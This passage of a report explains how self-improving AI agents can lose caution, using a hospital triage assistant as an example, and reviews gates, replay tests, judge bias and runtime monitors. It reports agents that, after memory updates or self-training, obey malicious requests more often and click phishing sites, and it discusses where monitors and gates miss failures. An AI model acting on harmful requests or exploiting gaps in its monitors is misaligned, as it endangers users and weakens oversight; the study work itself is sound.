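Changing the working procedure can have a similar effect, even without memory. The researchers used AFlow to search for the procedure that solved the largest number of ordinary programming problems. The search began with a procedure that wrote a single answer and ended with one that wrote three answers and chose among them in a final step. Under the new procedure, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

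The final step tended to prefer the more detailed answer. In one case, it chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message pretending to. A refusal contains no code at all, so it would usually lose such a contest. If each of three answers is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the final step chooses a refusal only when it has nothing else, the system refuses with probability

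0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is close to the observed 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck. The calculation treats the three answers as independent, but a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again.

Shao and colleagues added an instruction to the final step to pay attention to safety, which raised refusals only to 13.1%. A stricter rule would refuse a request if any of the three answers was a refusal. On the same assumptions, this rule would refuse 74% of malicious requests. If each answer also had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless request, the system would refuse about 6% of harmless requests. For the triage assistant, the equivalent rule would send a caller to the nurse if any of three drafts said "urgent", which would give the nurse more work.

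### Forgetting in the model's weights

Caution can also disappear when an update changes the model itself. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training on a new skill can damage an old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. As a toy example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² at refusing harmful requests and (w − 3)² at coding. Training on refusals sets w to 1. If the developers then train only on coding, w moves to 3 and the error on refusals rises from 0 to 4. The coding examples contain no harmful requests, so training on them does nothing to keep w near 1.

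Training on an equal mixture would settle at w = 2, with an error of 1 on each skill. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find values that suit both skills much better than this, but only if the training data includes both.

Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on their own generated data, including models trained with Absolute-Zero, and all of them became less safe. They also trained two small models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so a model could pass a test that compared it only with the previous version. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Some of the tested models were base models, which have had little training to refuse requests, so a commercial assistant's safety may not decline by the same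 amount.

SEAgent, a different system from SE-Agent, showed the clearest change in behaviour. It operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. The researchers describe this as catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness, but the model may still recognise a phishing site and click anyway because its training favoured finishing the task. Asking it to label the sites would help to distinguish between these explanations.

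Retrieved text doesn't change the model's weights, so an engineer can switch off the memory to test whether the records or the weights are making the triage assistant careless. If the assistant becomes careful again, the records were overriding its caution, and the hospital can delete or limit them. If it stays careless and had already been retrained, the fault is probably in the weights, and the hospital must restore an earlier version or train the model again. If developers retrain the model on calls that it handled carelessly because of its memory, the carelessness may end up in the weights, and emptying the memory will no longer help.

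### Tests with other memories

Cheng and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank on harmless problems, so their test is close to a replication. The table shows the share of answers that met their standards of trustworthiness before the agent had any memories and after it had finished all the tasks in each subject.

| Subject | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2% → 79.9% | 81.3% → 79.8% |
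| Mathematics | 55.0% → 50.7% | 69.0% → 67.3% |
| Code | 46.2% → 39.5% | 84.6% → 84.4% |
| Tool use | 77.5% → 76.2% | 75.8% → 58.1% |

All eight figures fell, but several of the changes are too small to mean much. With another memory system, DC, trustworthiness in science rose for both models, from 75.3% to 81.5% and from 71.4% to 78.2%. The score also covers more than safety, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean less caution. The most worrying change is in tool use, where GPT-5.2's score fell by almost 18 points, because that work most resembles the web tasks of Zhao and colleagues. With TAME, the memory system that attaches warnings to stored strategies, the same model's score fell by only 3.4 points.

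*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when some of their memories are misleading. Its 108 question cases cover seven areas, including healthcare, finance and transport. Each case mixes sound records with misleading ones, which are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or draw too broad a conclusion. As in the prescription example, agents understated the risk of a practice when a memory held only its successes, such as gains from heavily leveraged investments.

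Memory made unsafe advice much more common in these question cases. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27.3% of cases without memory and 67.0% with it. Qwen3-32B's rates were 50.5% and 85.2%. But the researchers wrote the misleading records themselves, so these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work.

Another 83 cases involved sequences of actions with software tools, and memory made almost no difference in these. In the first round, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of cases without memory and 77.1% with it. The unsafe rate rose to 89.2% by the third round in both conditions, which suggests that the later cases were harder. A hospital that tested only the version with memory could have mistaken this rise for a gradual loss of caution.

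Telling agents to be skeptical of the records helped with the questions but did little for the tool tasks. Letting agents correct their memories before answering and, in the question cases, search the web worked better. Gemini's unsafe advice in the first round fell from 67% to 19%, though part of the improvement may have come from new information found on the web.

### Refusal as a measure of caution

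Many of these tests measure whether an agent obeys a harmful instruction. That matters for an agent that strangers can instruct, but in most dangerous tasks nobody asks for anything harmful. The 58-year-old with the tight chest wanted ordinary advice. To be cautious with him, the assistant had to ask about his arm and hand the call to a nurse if it was unsure. An assistant could refuse every malicious request and still skip that question, or ask it and still obey some malicious requests. A habit of pressing on with the task might weaken both kinds of caution, but the tests measure only refusal. The hospital could measure caution with ordinary calls by giving each new version the same set of uncertain calls and counting how many it passes to a nurse.

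AI judges add a further uncertainty, though a judge that makes errors at a constant rate would not by itself create a decline. If it misjudges 5% of safe answers and 5% of harmful ones, and p is the true share of harmful answers, it reports

0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p = 0.05 + 0.9p

A real increase of 10 percentage points then appears as 9. But memory could change the style of the answers, which would change the judge's error rate. For example, a judge might be more likely to count a neatly numbered plan as a completed harmful task.

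Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and report that its verdicts correlated strongly with people's. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and report that it was 96.2% accurate on 50 answers that people had labelled. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 50 gives 96.2%, so the figure must come from some other count or an average. Neither check compared the judge's errors on answers written with and without memory, and the argument about a decline depends on that comparison.

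### Limits forgotten during a long task

An agent can also lose track of a restriction within one task, before any update. Suppose a caller tells the triage assistant at the start that he takes a blood thinner, then talks for ten minutes about a headache and mentions that he bumped his head yesterday. Someone on blood thinners needs urgent attention after a head injury. The transcript still contains the fact that he takes one, but the assistant may no longer use it when sorting the call.

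Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *behavioral state decay* in *Remember When It Matters*. An agent may note a requirement early on and later break it while fixing something unrelated. A larger memory store or a longer transcript does not necessarily help, because the information is often still in the model's context.

One remedy is a second agent that reads the last eight messages at every step and keeps its own notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. Before each action by the main agent, it either sends a short reminder or stays silent. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed Gold status although the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Without the second agent, the main agent granted compensation based on his claim. When the second agent was present, it reminded the main agent to rely on the records.

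With Claude Opus 4.6 sending the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39 of 85 command-line tasks, up from 32. On 278 customer-service tasks, its success rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. The study reports completed tasks, but not how often agents broke a restriction with and without reminders. Opus is also the stronger model, so Sonnet may have benefited from Opus's general advice. When Opus helped another copy of Opus, that copy completed only two more command-line tasks.

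Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which the second agent gave guidance but kept no notes. It scored 60.8% on the customer-service tasks, against 61.2% for the full system in the same comparison, so most of the average gain there may come from a second look at each step. The notes did seem to matter in the airline tasks, where success fell from 68% to 62% with guidance alone and rose to 78% with the full system, a difference of eight tasks out of 50 between the two versions.

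The second agent sometimes stated guesses too confidently, and when a smaller model filled the role without special training, the main agent performed slightly worse. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, the industry has no standard solution to the problem. Successful reminders often came just before an action that changed something, such as altering a booking. For the caller on blood thinners, the reminder would have to come before the assistant put him on the routine list and ended the call.

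## Testing a learned change before it takes effect

A *gate* is a test that an update must pass before it can affect real decisions. The hospital has to test how the whole assistant behaves with the update in place. Checking that each record is correct before storing it, as some of the memory systems above do, is not enough, because correct lessons from harmless work can still make an agent less careful.

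Suppose the nurses complain that the triage assistant sends them too many people with heartburn. The assistant reviews those calls and proposes a lesson: "Burning in the chest after a meal is routine if the caller has had it before. If it is new, refer." This lesson would have saved time on nearly all of those calls. But it would also apply to a man who has had heartburn for years and is now having a heart attack, which can feel much the same.

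*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a change that fixes one problem causes another. Agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures in simulated apps and customer service, and separate software replayed stored sessions with each rule in place. About 630 rules helped with the failure that had prompted them, but 211 of these, or one in three, made the agent worse at something it had previously done well. The true share could be higher, because the software replayed at most five sessions per round and could miss damage elsewhere. It could also be lower, because agents' results vary from run to run and some of the damage found may have been chance.

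### Replaying old cases

The hospital first freezes the lesson and installs it in a separate copy of the assistant. If the assistant could keep editing the lesson during the test, the results would apply to a version that no longer exists. The copy must not write to the live memory, and the assistant must not be able to change the test. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, an agent can propose a rule but cannot edit the evaluator, the stored cases or the record of approvals.

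The copy then sorts 1,000 old calls for which the hospital has established the right answer. The current version sorts 900 of them correctly (90.0%), and the new version sorts 925 correctly (92.5%).

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, recommends comparing the two versions case by case, as software engineers do before a release. In the hospital's test, 30 calls change from fail to pass and 5 change from pass to fail. Engineers call the second kind of change a *regression*. Zhang divides each count by the number of cases that could have changed in that direction:

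fix rate = 30 / 100 = 30%

regression rate = 5 / 900 ≈ 0.6%

These rates look excellent, but the hospital still has to look at the five calls. Four came from people with first-time heartburn who now go to the nurse unnecessarily. The fifth came from the man with the heart attack, whom the new version puts on the routine list. With the corrected score from the ratings example, where a referral earns 0.9, correct reassurance earns 1 and a missed emergency costs 100, the update is a disaster:

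| Change | Calls | Effect per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary referral becomes routine | 30 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| Routine call becomes an unnecessary referral | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Emergency moves from the nurse to the routine list | 1 | −100.9 | −100.9 |
| **All changes** | **35** | | **−98.3** |

The update would need more than 1,000 fixes of this kind to make up for the one missed emergency. A simpler and safer rule is to reject any update that breaks an emergency case, however many other cases it fixes.

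AgentDevel, Zhang's system for improving agents, accepted a candidate with these counts, 30 fixes and 5 regressions. This was reasonable because the test measured how well an agent used software tools, and no failure could hurt anyone. The system proposed 11 candidates in a row and accepted eight, which together fixed 142 cases and broke 25. It rejected one that fixed 42 cases and broke 28, although that candidate would have raised the number of passes by 14.

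The gate in AgentDevel also checks whether an update fixes the type of failure it was meant to fix. For the candidate with 30 fixes, 78% of the improvements were in the intended type, compared with 41% for the candidate with 42. Fixes in unrelated cases are harder to explain and may not last. Zhang lets developers set their own thresholds, so a hospital could add the rule about emergencies.

Zhang also ran the system without its gate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Without the gate, the success rate on unseen tasks was slightly higher (35.0% instead of 34.2%), but regressions during development rose from 18 to 95. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have removed the gate. The totals are hard to reconcile. Both systems started from the same version, and fixes minus regressions came to 196 with the gate and 135 without it, yet the system without the gate ended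 up passing more development tasks.

AgentDevel's gate also reuses the tasks that guided the changes. With the gate, the final agent passed 78.5% of those WebArena tasks but only 34.2% of the unseen ones. The hospital should therefore set aside some test calls that the assistant has never learned from. If the assistant uses its mistakes on those calls to rewrite the lesson, the hospital needs new calls for the next test.

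### When a replay can mislead

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the results for some calls will change even if the update does nothing. Suppose each version sorts a difficult call correctly 90% of the time. If the hospital runs each version once, the chance that the old one passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Among 100 such calls, about nine would look like regressions and another nine like fixes.

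Running each test case several times helps, especially for emergencies. If the new version misses a particular heart attack 10% of the time, one run will probably not reveal the problem, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9²⁰). The hospital should count the case as a failure if any run misses the heart attack.

The transcript of a recorded call also has no reply if the new version asks a question that nobody asked the caller, such as whether the pain has spread to the jaw. A nurse or another language model could play the caller, but would have to invent the answer.

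Some tasks are impractical to replay. Tayebati and colleagues could not test rules for command-line tasks by replay, because this would have required rebuilding the computer environment each time. Their system instead checked whether the original failure became less common over the next three sessions, and did not check for damage elsewhere. It rejected no rules in the four command-line runs.

### Estimating results from old records

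Replay shows what the new version would decide but not how the callers would have fared. If the old version chose its actions partly at random and the hospital recorded the probabilities, it can estimate the new version's average result as

(1/n) Σ w r

Here n is the number of records, r is the result of the action in each record, and w is the new version's probability of that action divided by the old version's. If the new version would choose an action twice as often, each old record of that action counts double. For one group of similar callers, the expected value of w × r under the old version is

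Σ old(a) × [new(a) / old(a)] × r(a) = Σ new(a) × r(a)

where r(a) is the average result of action a. The old probabilities cancel, leaving the average result of the new version.

Suppose the old assistant referred 20% of callers with borderline symptoms to a nurse and reassured the other 80%. Let r be 1 if the caller needed no further help that week and 0 otherwise. Of 100 records, 18 of the 20 referrals and 56 of the 80 reassurances have a result of 1, so the old average is 0.74. The new version would refer half the callers. Referrals therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, reassurances get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the estimate is

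(18 × 2.5 + 56 × 0.625) / 100 = 0.80

Now suppose the new version would send a paramedic to 30% of these callers, refer 35% and reassure 35%, and that the old version never sent a paramedic. The weight for sending one would require division by zero, and there are no records to weight. The formula adds up only the other two actions and gives

(18 × 1.75 + 56 × 0.4375) / 100 = 0.56

The estimate counts every paramedic visit as a failure. The true average could be anywhere from 0.56, if none of the visits help, to 0.86, if all of them do. The weights average 0.70 when they should average about 1, which is a warning sign.

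Rare actions cause a milder form of this problem. If the old version took an action once in 1,000 calls and the new one would take it half the time, the weight is 500, and a single record could move the estimate from 0 to 0.5. The ratios also multiply over a long conversation, so if the new version is 1.2 times as likely to ask each of 20 questions, the weight for the whole call is 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

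The formula may not help at all with the heartburn lesson. If the old assistant always sent callers with recurrent heartburn to a nurse, the hospital has no record of what happens when they go on the routine list. It can still replay the old calls and use the nurses' diagnoses to count how many callers with heart attacks the changed assistant would have put on that list, but it cannot estimate how many of them would have died.

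### Testing a lesson where it should not apply

Old calls may include few heart attacks that feel like heartburn, so the hospital also needs test calls that resemble the original cases but require a different answer. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, made such tests part of a gate for an agent's memory. The agent must write each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check it. The gate then applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests:

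- **Eight target cases**, where the lesson should help. The average score must rise by at least 3 percentage points.
- **Sixteen boundary cases**, where the lesson might wrongly apply. It may fail at most 5% of them, which with 16 cases means none.
- **Sixteen archived cases** that the agent already handles well. The average loss must be at most 1 percentage point.

In one example, an agent learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. The rule raised the score on target cases by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 boundary cases, because some users wanted a second event or a change to a reminder. The system narrowed the rule to cases where exactly one event matched and the user clearly wanted a new time. The revised rule passed every boundary case and still raised the target score by 7.6 points. The hospital could narrow the heartburn lesson in the same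 way, by excluding callers who are sweating, short of breath or in pain anywhere else.

In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Of those it rejected, 101 had improved the target cases enough to pass but had failed an average of 23% of boundary cases. Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows how many stored lessons later caused harm on separate tests, and the agent's success on WebArena.

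| Version of the gate | Harmful lessons among those stored | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No boundary cases | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| No archived cases | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| An AI judge instead of automatic checks | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| No narrowing of failed lessons | 4.4% | 37.1% |

Boundary cases made a large difference, probably because a lesson that is too broad can still do well on the cases it came from. When the system discarded lessons that it could have narrowed, it lost useful ones, and the average gain on target cases fell from 12.9 to 10.6 points (last row).

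Sixteen boundary cases are a small sample. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, a lesson that passes all 16 could still fail up to 17% of similar cases. Tang and colleagues choose cases that look likely to expose a fault, which makes the test harder than a random sample but also makes a general failure rate difficult to infer. They report that stored lessons failed an average of 1.28% of boundary cases. Since a single failure in 16 should have disqualified a lesson, this average must come from a larger or separate test.

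The method also depends on automatic checks, such as whether a booking database contains the right flight. The gate excludes tasks without a reliable check. The hospital couldn't use a database to confirm that a call about chest pain was routine, so it would need clinicians to label its boundary cases.

### When the judge prefers the new version

If clinicians cannot label enough calls, the hospital might use a language model to judge them. The model may favour an update for the wrong reason, for example because the new version's explanations are more fluent. If this bias is constant, collecting more judgements does not remove it.

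Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes measuring this bias separately for every update. A trusted procedure, such as a panel of clinicians, scores a sample of calls that the AI judge has also scored, and the difference shows how much the judge overrates the new version. The update passes only if

d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − B ≥ δ

where d is the improvement according to the judge, n is the number of test calls, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. The square root is an allowance for luck, and e is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. With 5,000 calls and e = 1%, it is 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. B is a cautious upper estimate of the judge's bias. The update must also pass similar tests on abilities that the hospital wants to protect, and meet fixed requirements such as limits on which tools the agent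 may use.

Lonkar tested this rule in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. Each update was equally likely to be good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a true change of −0.10). The required improvement was 0.05. A naive version of the rule made the same allowance for luck but left out B.

When the judge overrated updates by 0.25, harmful updates appeared to improve the system by 0.15, and the naive rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The chance that all ten updates in a campaign are good is 1 in 1,024, so about three campaigns should have contained no harmful updates, and the rule failed in practically all the others. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 records did not change the result. When the judge overrated updates by only 0.10, harmful updates appeared to make no difference, and the naive rule accepted none.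 The high failure rate therefore depends on a bias large enough to push harmful updates past the threshold.

The full rule accepted no harmful updates under any of these conditions, but with 5,000 records in each sample, it failed to accept between 24% and 47% of the good ones, depending on the bias. With 20,000 records, it accepted all the good updates.

A hospital may not have enough data to test updates this way. Lonkar calculates that a cautious design needs about 85,000 records for each measure of performance to be reasonably sure of accepting an update that beats its threshold by 0.10. At 200 calls a day, that would take about 14 months. The hundredth update would need about 232,000 records, because the rule becomes stricter with each attempt. If it didn't, a useless update would eventually pass by luck. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one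 of 14 passes is 51%.

The correction also fails if the trusted sample is unrepresentative. In a second simulation, the judge overrated updates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the sample used to measure its bias. The full rule then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. Such a difference in bias could arise if the clinicians scored only daytime calls and the judge was more biased on night calls.

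All these results come from random numbers with known properties, and Lonkar did not test the rule on a working agent. Lonkar warns that an average score can hide a rare catastrophe and recommends a separate limit for such events. In the heartburn example, the limit would be that no known emergency may move to the routine list.

### Shadow operation and staged release

An update that passes these tests can next run in *shadow mode*. The new version sorts every live call, but only the current version's decision takes effect. This tests the update on current calls rather than last year's. If the two versions disagree on 2% of calls, a nurse has four disagreements a day to review, but she will not see calls that both versions sort wrongly in the same way.

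Shadow mode also cannot show how people react to the new version's decisions. To learn that, the hospital could run a *canary release*, in which the new version handles a small share of calls. Lonkar recommends setting the limits and stopping conditions in advance. The new version must not change during the trial. If it did, the hospital would be observing a version that had never passed the earlier tests.

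Releasing an update for a small share of calls limits how many callers it affects, but rare errors take longer to appear. Suppose 2% of calls are emergencies and the new version misses one emergency in ten. If it handles 5% of calls, or ten a day, it will miss an emergency about once every 50 days. A two-week trial would have about a three in four chance of including no missed emergencies. The hospital might then release the update for all calls, and the new version would miss an emergency about every two and a half days.

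The trial is therefore much more useful if a nurse also checks every routine decision by the new version within a few minutes. She would check fewer than ten calls a day, and could ring a caller back while there was still time to help.

### A gate compared with later rollback

The hospital could also release updates freely and restore the old version if performance fell. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, using simulated robots whose skills are neural networks. They deliberately introduced 12 faulty skill versions. With no gate, all 12 would have gone into use.

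A gate that tested each version on separate practice attempts stopped all 12. A detector that looked for a drop in performance after release caught nine. The three it missed all came from runs with the same random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), so they may share a cause.

The gate also rejected 22.5% of sound versions, because each skill was tested on a limited number of attempts and the results varied. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed updates are sound and 10 are faulty. A gate with these rates would reject all 10 faulty updates and about 20 sound ones, so two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm if the old version still works well. But during an outbreak, a sound update might make the assistant start treating mild breathlessness as urgent, and rejecting that update would leave callers in danger.

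The gate caught all 12 faulty versions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration method nearly guaranteed this result. Even without that problem, catching 12 out of 12 would be consistent with missing up to 22% of faulty versions. Still, the comparison supports using a gate for dangerous tasks, because a detector can act only after the faulty version has started making decisions. In a hospital, the nine faults the detector caught would already have affected patients.

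### Updates that pass separately and fail together

Two sound updates can be dangerous together. Suppose one lesson tells the triage assistant not to ask about medication if the hospital's file lists it, and another tells it not to open the file for callers with simple symptoms. Either lesson is harmless alone, because the assistant still learns about medication from the file or from the caller. With both, it may never find out that a caller who has bumped his head takes a blood thinner.

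Testing every combination of lessons soon becomes impractical, since 70 lessons form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. Tayebati and colleagues instead use a *regression guard*, which turns on all the active rules together and replays every case in the stored collection. The test fails if any case's score drops by 0.05 or more on any measure, even if other cases improve.

Although each approved rule had passed its own test, the guard did not prevent a decline in one run, in which GPT-5.6 Luna worked through tasks in simulated apps. In the first quarter of the run, the agent scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without self-written rules. In the last quarter, it scored 0.016 lower. By then, the average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and the agent was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the agent without rules.

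Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or that the agent had too much text to attend to, but they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data. The decline could also be partly chance. By their statistical test, a run in which nothing was really changing would have about a 2% probability of showing such a trend. They had this kind of data for five runs, so the probability that at least one would show such a trend by chance is about 10%.

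The researchers give three reasons why the guard could have missed a real decline. It replayed only sessions in which something had gone wrong, but the decline appeared across all tasks. It looked for large losses in single cases, so it could miss a small loss spread over many. A replay also may not reproduce how the agent searches its rules during live work. The hospital could reduce these gaps by regularly testing the complete assistant, with its normal search switched on, on a random sample of recent calls and checking the average result as well as each case.

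Losses can also accumulate when each update is compared only with the previous version, as in the gradual decline in safety that Shao and colleagues observed during self-training. If a gate lets each update lose up to 1 percentage point on emergencies, 20 updates could lose 20 points without any of them failing. Lonkar's rule avoids this by comparing every update with a fixed reference version. When the reference itself becomes outdated, its replacement must pass a test against the old one, and the permitted losses add up to

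ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

where ε (epsilon) is the loss allowed against the current reference and each ρ (rho) is the loss allowed at one of the k replacements. The hospital can then see how much performance it has agreed to risk since the first version.

In the experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, running the agents with the whole system of tests and repairs cost 1.72 times as much as running them without it and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. They did not compare the system with an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so they did not measure the benefit of the gate itself.

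### Hazards missing from the tests

A gate can distinguish two versions of a lesson only if their test results differ. For example, a second version of the heartburn lesson might also make the assistant treat jaw pain as a dental problem. If no test call mentions jaw pain, the two versions give identical results, and the gate must accept both or reject both, however many times the same calls are run.

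Testing on more old calls helps only if they include the hazard, and even 3,000 calls would probably not include a rare heart attack whose only symptom is an aching jaw. A cardiologist who knows this symptom could write a test call for it in a few minutes. The hospital could also add cases from other hospitals' accident reports. None of these sources would provide a test for the symptoms of a virus that has not appeared yet.

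## Detecting errors while the system is running

A version of the triage assistant that passes every test can still contain faults. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a working system for signs of error or approaching danger. An early alarm can protect the caller who is still on the line, and the hospital can at least learn from a later one that the assistant has been getting worse.

### What a monitor can watch

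| Signal | What would raise an alarm at the hospital | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | A call resembles none of the earlier ones | Errors on ordinary-looking calls |
| The system's uncertainty | The assistant gives "routine" only a 60% chance of being right | Confident errors |
| Actions and their predicted consequences | The assistant is about to end a chest-pain call without asking about arm pain | Dangers that neither the rules nor the predictions cover |
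| Later outcomes | More routine callers than usual turn up in the emergency department | Harm that nobody reports, and all harm until the reports arrive |

The hardest error to catch is a confident one on a familiar input. The assistant has handled hundreds of calls like that of the 58-year-old with the tight chest, so his call doesn't look unusual. Its notes all support "routine", so it gives that answer a 99% chance of being right. A rule requiring the assistant to ask about arm pain could catch the mistake, but only if somebody had thought to write it. A model that learned to predict consequences from the same files would correctly predict that the caller would be satisfied, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake either. A later hospital admission would reveal it, but too late to help him.

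Better estimates of uncertainty would not remove this gap. A system is *calibrated* if its ratings match how often it is right, so that it is right in 99% of the decisions it rates at 99%. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would make about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions rated at 99%. A nurse who was sent only the calls rated below 95% would see none of those errors.

Input monitors have a similar weakness when the right answer changes but the callers' words stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a classifier for mental-health data whose performance declined during the simulation. One check compared 22 input features with their earlier values. It raised occasional alarms even before anything had changed, and its alarms were unrelated to the size of the change, while another check never raised an alarm.

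Signals of novelty and uncertainty can also produce false alarms or miss failures. Liu and colleagues trained a robot monitor on human takeovers and compared it with monitors that measured disagreement among several copies of the robot's policy. The disagreement monitors raised many false alarms when the robot was about to grasp or release something, because people had demonstrated those moments in different ways. A monitor that measured how well a neural network could reconstruct the camera image missed many failures, because a peg beside a tight hole looks almost the same as a peg in it.

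### A running total for gradual decline

Outcomes can reveal a decline even when no single call looks suspicious. A standard method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces to Page (1954). After each decision, the hospital updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l_t)

Here l_t is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the latest result at a raised error rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate. Suppose the normal rate is 2% and the hospital wants to know if it rises to 6%. Then

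after an error, l = ln(0.06 / 0.02) ≈ 1.10

after a correct decision, l = ln(0.94 / 0.98) ≈ −0.042

Each error raises the total, and each correct decision lowers it slightly. The total never falls below zero, so a good month can't hide a bad week that follows. The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches 5, which means the results since it last left zero are at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable at the raised error rate as at the normal one.

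While the error rate is 2%, the total tends to fall, by an average of 0.019 per decision. At 6%, the average change is

0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 ≈ 0.0267

so the total takes about 5 / 0.0267 ≈ 190 decisions to reach the threshold. That is about one day of calls, with 11 errors instead of the usual four. The true average is somewhat shorter, because the total cannot fall below zero. By a similar approximation, the hospital would get a false alarm about once every two months.

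These figures depend on the two rates the hospital chose. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's output word by word, notes that with the wrong probabilities the total accumulates noise instead of evidence. If the assistant's error rate rose only to 3%, the total would still tend to fall, and an alarm might take a very long time to sound. The hospital could run a second total for a rise from 2% to 3%, but detecting that rise would take about 2,300 decisions.

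The same kind of total can test whether a model's probabilities still match what happens. In an example from the 2025 calibration study, a factory model that predicts which parts will fail inspection becomes unreliable after a supplier changes its material. The chart is meant to show that the model has lost calibration and roughly when this happened.

### Late and missing outcomes

The estimate of 190 decisions assumes that the hospital learns immediately whether each decision was right. The table shows how the delay grows when the hospital does not find out right away, assuming 200 calls a day.

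| What the hospital learns | Decisions before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, at once | 190 | 1 day |
| The outcomes of a random tenth of calls, at once | 1,900 | 9 days |
| Every outcome, a month late | 6,200 | 31 days |
| One error in ten, with all other calls counted as correct | No alarm in practice | – |

In the last case, the recorded error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. Both rates are far below the 2% set as normal, so the total stays near zero and the chart shows no problem, even though the assistant is making three times as many mistakes. The hospital could cut the delay to about 1,900 decisions by resetting the method's two rates to 0.2% and 0.6%, but it would need to know how many errors go unreported.

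In the drift simulation above, a detector designed to detect a drop in precision of more than 5% raised an alarm soon after the decline began if it received outcomes immediately. When outcomes arrived months or years late, as is realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

A missing outcome still contains some information, however. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose biomarker has not crossed a threshold after three months and who is therefore less likely to cross it at all. Suppose the assistant wrongly sorts 2% of callers as routine, and 80% of those people reach the emergency department within a week. If a caller has not appeared by then, the chance that his sorting was wrong is

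(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4%

The hospital could use this provisional figure instead of waiting a month or counting him as a success. The figure would be too low if people had started going to another hospital, or if a new illness took longer to become serious.

### Conformal tests

CUSUM requires the hospital to choose a normal error rate and a raised one. *Conformal* methods instead compare each new case with a calibration set of earlier cases. Each case gets a score for how badly the prediction missed, such as the gap between the assistant's stated probability of an emergency and the outcome (1 for an emergency, 0 otherwise). The *conformal p-value* of a new case is roughly the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. If 4 of 99 earlier scores exceed the new one, the p-value is about 5/100, or 0.05.

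The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. If so, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hospital can then build a set of plausible answers for each call by keeping every answer with a p-value above 0.1. These sets will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A nurse could take any call whose set contains both "routine" and "urgent". But the guarantee is an average over all calls, so the sets could miss the right answer much more often for callers over 80.

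A conformal test for change works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small, multiplying the stake by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.05 raises the stake by 45%, and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the probability that the stake ever reaches some level c is at most 1/c. With an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row from the start would trigger the alarm.

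Standard versions of this test also react to harmless changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) found that one raised an alarm on data from a medical-expenditure survey even though the mix of people had changed in a way that made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. Their own test gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. For example, if callers in their twenties become twice as common, each earlier caller of that age counts double. This test raised no alarm on the survey data, but it did raise one on corrupted photographs once the corruption became severe.

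Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases each method needed before it raised an alarm about a harmful change, averaged over 200 runs. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

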